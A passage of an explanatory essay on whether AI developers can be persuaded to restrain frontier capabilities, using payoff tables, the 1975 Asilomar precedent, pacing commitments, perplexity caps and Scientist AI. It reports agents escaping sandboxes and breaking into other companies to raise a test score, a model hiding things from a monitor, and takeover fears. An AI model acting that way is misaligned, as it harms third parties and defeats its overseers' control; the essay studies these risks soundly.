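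The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, sees the same trend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the institute reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

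One proposed remedy would break the strict form of the norm. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The scoring does not involve a monitor, so the model does not learn to please one. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

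An exception for training that makes reasoning more informative would be much harder to check than the one for cleanup gotos. Someone outside the company cannot see whether a reward favours honest reasoning or reasoning that only looks harmless.

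## Could persuasion limit the most powerful AI capabilities?

Persuasion has led the heads of the main AI companies to say publicly that the most powerful AI needs limits, but the limits they had adopted by early December 2026 were small. A programmer who gave up goto benefited regardless of what other programmers did, but an AI company that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals without making anyone much safer.

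People worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction, and about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. They also worry about AI that can copy itself and keep running against its owners' wishes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. If a company made a mistake with any of these capabilities, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

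### How a rival's choice changes the payoff

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back. The table shows A's payoffs in invented points, and B's payoffs mirror them.

| Situation | A's choice | If B holds back | If B does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using goto | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| | Go ahead | 2 | 2 |
| Powerful AI, no danger | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| | Go ahead | 4 | 1 |
| Powerful AI, shared danger | Hold back | 3 | −2 |
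| | Go ahead | 2 | −1 |

With goto, A can ignore B, because clearer code earns A an extra point whatever B does. With powerful AI, if there is no danger, A always gains a point by going ahead. B reasons the same way, so both go ahead and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the companies.

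In the last two rows, both developers lose two points if either goes ahead, to represent the expected harm from losing control of the AI. A now does better by making the same choice as B, whether that is to hold back or go ahead.

Whether A should hold back therefore depends on how much A trusts B to do the same. Let h be the expected harm and q the probability that B holds back. A always loses one point by holding back. This prevents the harm only if B holds back too, so it saves q × h points on average, and A should hold back if q × h is greater than 1. If h is 2, A has to think B is more likely than not to hold back. If h is 10, any probability above one in ten is enough.

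Extra rivals make restraint harder. If A has five rivals and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is about 33 per cent, so the harm has to exceed three points.

The model assumes that a second developer adds no danger once the first has gone ahead. If every extra developer makes an accident more likely, A has more reason to hold back even if the other developer doesn't. Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the group AI Impacts, similarly argued in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that people are too quick to assume that AI development is an arms race. If the winner's own AI is likely to destroy the winner, entering the race makes little sense whatever the others do.

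### Reasons to expect restraint

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their leaders share some of the fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all published arguments for regulating the most advanced AI in a five-week period that summer.

Some of their employees went further in July, when they signed a request for the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to The Decoder, they wanted the ability to slow development if necessary but did not call for a stop. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, which is the problem in the payoff table.

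They could also point to a recent accident. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He urged every company to act as if the accident had been its own.

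OpenAI held back for a time. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reported in August that the company was slowing the development and release of new models. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

Amodei gave another reason why persuasion might work better now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. He argued that developers could have done little with extra time then, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. Current models do show it, so a delay of a year or two would give researchers something to study.

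Amodei also describes how a norm can spread between rivals. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so it encourages its rivals to do that as well as to adopt safety practices.

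### What biologists did in 1975

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves involved joining genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One might have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other used genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. Laboratories appear to have complied with the request.

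In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure labs, and many also needed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into conditions for its research grants in 1976. Companies followed them voluntarily. From the late 1970s NIH relaxed the rules in stages, as researchers gained experience and found no sign of the harm they had feared.

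Asilomar resembles the campaign against goto in some ways. Biologists had a replacement, weakened bacteria, that let them carry on with most of their work, and the rules allowed for different levels of risk. The rules were sometimes hard to enforce. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that a team in San Francisco had copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

The biologists also had advantages that AI developers lack. Their full moratorium lasted only about seven months, and Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, did not open until 1976. Most researchers depended on public grants, which NIH could withhold. As far as anyone knows, the biologists' containment worked, while OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

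### Other technologies that people left alone

Grace lists other technologies that people have pursued much less than their apparent value would suggest, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She finds human genetic modification especially interesting because many countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though it might have given them an advantage. AI Impacts has since collected more cases.

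These examples count against the claim that somebody will always build whatever is technically possible. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies had more than a billion users or made their developers a lot of money when people decided to hold back. A cloned child would also be much easier to notice than a training run.

One of Grace's examples shows how harmful restraint can be. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infections killed about half a million people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those people a successful vaccine would have saved.

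### Reasons to doubt it

The number of companies may not stay small for long. In a statement about AI policy, OpenAI predicts that powerful capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", because other developers, including those that let anyone download their models, will catch up. Each new developer is another rival that may not hold back.

People also disagree about how large the danger is. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei takes the benefits just as seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean that many more people suffer or die from diseases AI could have cured.

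Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object for a different reason. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse and accidents. A developer who agrees with them or with Andreessen will assign h a low value and see little reason to hold back.

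Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach, since only people inside a company can see which models its researchers use. Even insiders can overlook what their company is doing, as happened when Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally scored their models' reasoning.

Programmers had years to learn from their mistakes with goto, which mostly wasted working hours. Developers of powerful AI may have much less time. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the whole internet. His company sells AI, but he has little commercial reason to exaggerate how soon his industry could cause a disaster.

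### What promises achieved in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with strong enforcement. They left the choice of limits to governments, but the organizers suggested banning systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization.

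Companies' own promises proved easier to change. Since 2023, Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies reasoned as the payoff table predicts for a developer that doesn't trust its rivals.

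Anthropic then looked for ways to get others to exercise restraint too. In June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause, which Axios describes as a first for a leading developer. In September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

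Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) says the accord left open the possibility of later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

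Three more proposals appeared on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a new leading model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it. The company was also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

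The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what such steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, assuming that developers apply the waiting period to every improvement in their models:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
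| 14 days, as Anthropic adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low, and the other estimates are also very uncertain. He still considers the 14-day wait useful practice, but he wants companies to pause AI research soon, partly to show China they are serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

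Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he raised the slower speed in his comparison to 85 kilometres an hour.

Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors might react differently if a delay made the company lose its lead.

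Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

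Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Governments can bring countries into an agreement when no company could persuade them, but these talks will come after the red-lines campaign's deadline.

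### What would the companies measure?

Any agreed limit needs a measure that rivals accept. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A tester shows the model a text piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. If p stands for these probabilities, then:

```
loss       = average of -ln(p)
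perplexity = e^loss
```

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it predicts as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures to start the discussion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, soon published Anthropic's figures too, which suggests that rivals can sometimes persuade each other to share information.

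Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, nevertheless doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. He also thought that companies could easily manipulate the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Programmers similarly used fake loops to get round the strict rule against early exits.

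Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to focus on other kinds of improvement.

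### What law, audits and procurement could add

A law can change the payoffs. In the table, a penalty of more than one point for going ahead would make holding back the better choice for A, whatever B does and whether or not A fears the danger. But the penalty works only if inspectors catch the breach. If they catch one breach in five, the penalty has to exceed five points. This is why audits matter so much for rules about work done inside a company.

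Amodei's embedded evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, like the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. They could check whether a company's researchers waited 14 days. Amodei now wants a law requiring evaluators at every frontier developer. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Lifland supports most of this but expects disputes over what to block, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

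AI companies may also need legal permission to cooperate. Agreeing with rivals to slow down may break competition law, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

Lawsuits after the fact are a weaker tool. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety. Liability would deter a company least from risking the largest disasters, since no company could pay for damage that far exceeds its own value.

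Governments could also refuse to buy AI from developers that reject inspections. NIH's control over grants did much to make the recombinant DNA rules effective. But the US Defense Department's Ada requirement had little influence on programmers elsewhere. Purchasing rules also work best on products, but a company could break a limit on self-improvement with a model it never sells.

National laws don't bind foreign rivals. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. He would limit how much computing power companies may devote to AI research. Inspectors could find large data centres more easily than they could detect a breach of a waiting period, but they would still have to establish what the computers were doing.

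### Could AI without goals take the place of agents?

Programmers gave up goto once they had something else to use. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI as a possible replacement for powerful agents. It would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, it might answer "12 per cent". It would have no goal that depended on what happened next. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, later that year to develop the idea.

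Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a check on agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This resembles the automatic checks in coding tools, except that Scientist AI would be designed to have no goals of its own.

For some scientific work, an AI that answers questions well might be nearly as valuable as an agent. It is a poorer substitute when customers want the work done for them, as users of coding agents do. Bengio's design is also meant to remove the AI's goals rather than slow AI research, and a system that answers scientists' questions well could help them build more powerful AI faster.

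A programmer could also turn such a system back into an agent with very little code:

```
repeat
    action = ask which action is most likely to reach the goal
    carry out action
end repeat
```

The model inside this loop only answers questions, but the whole program pursues a goal. A rule requiring non-agentic AI would therefore have to cover the software around a model as well as the model itself.
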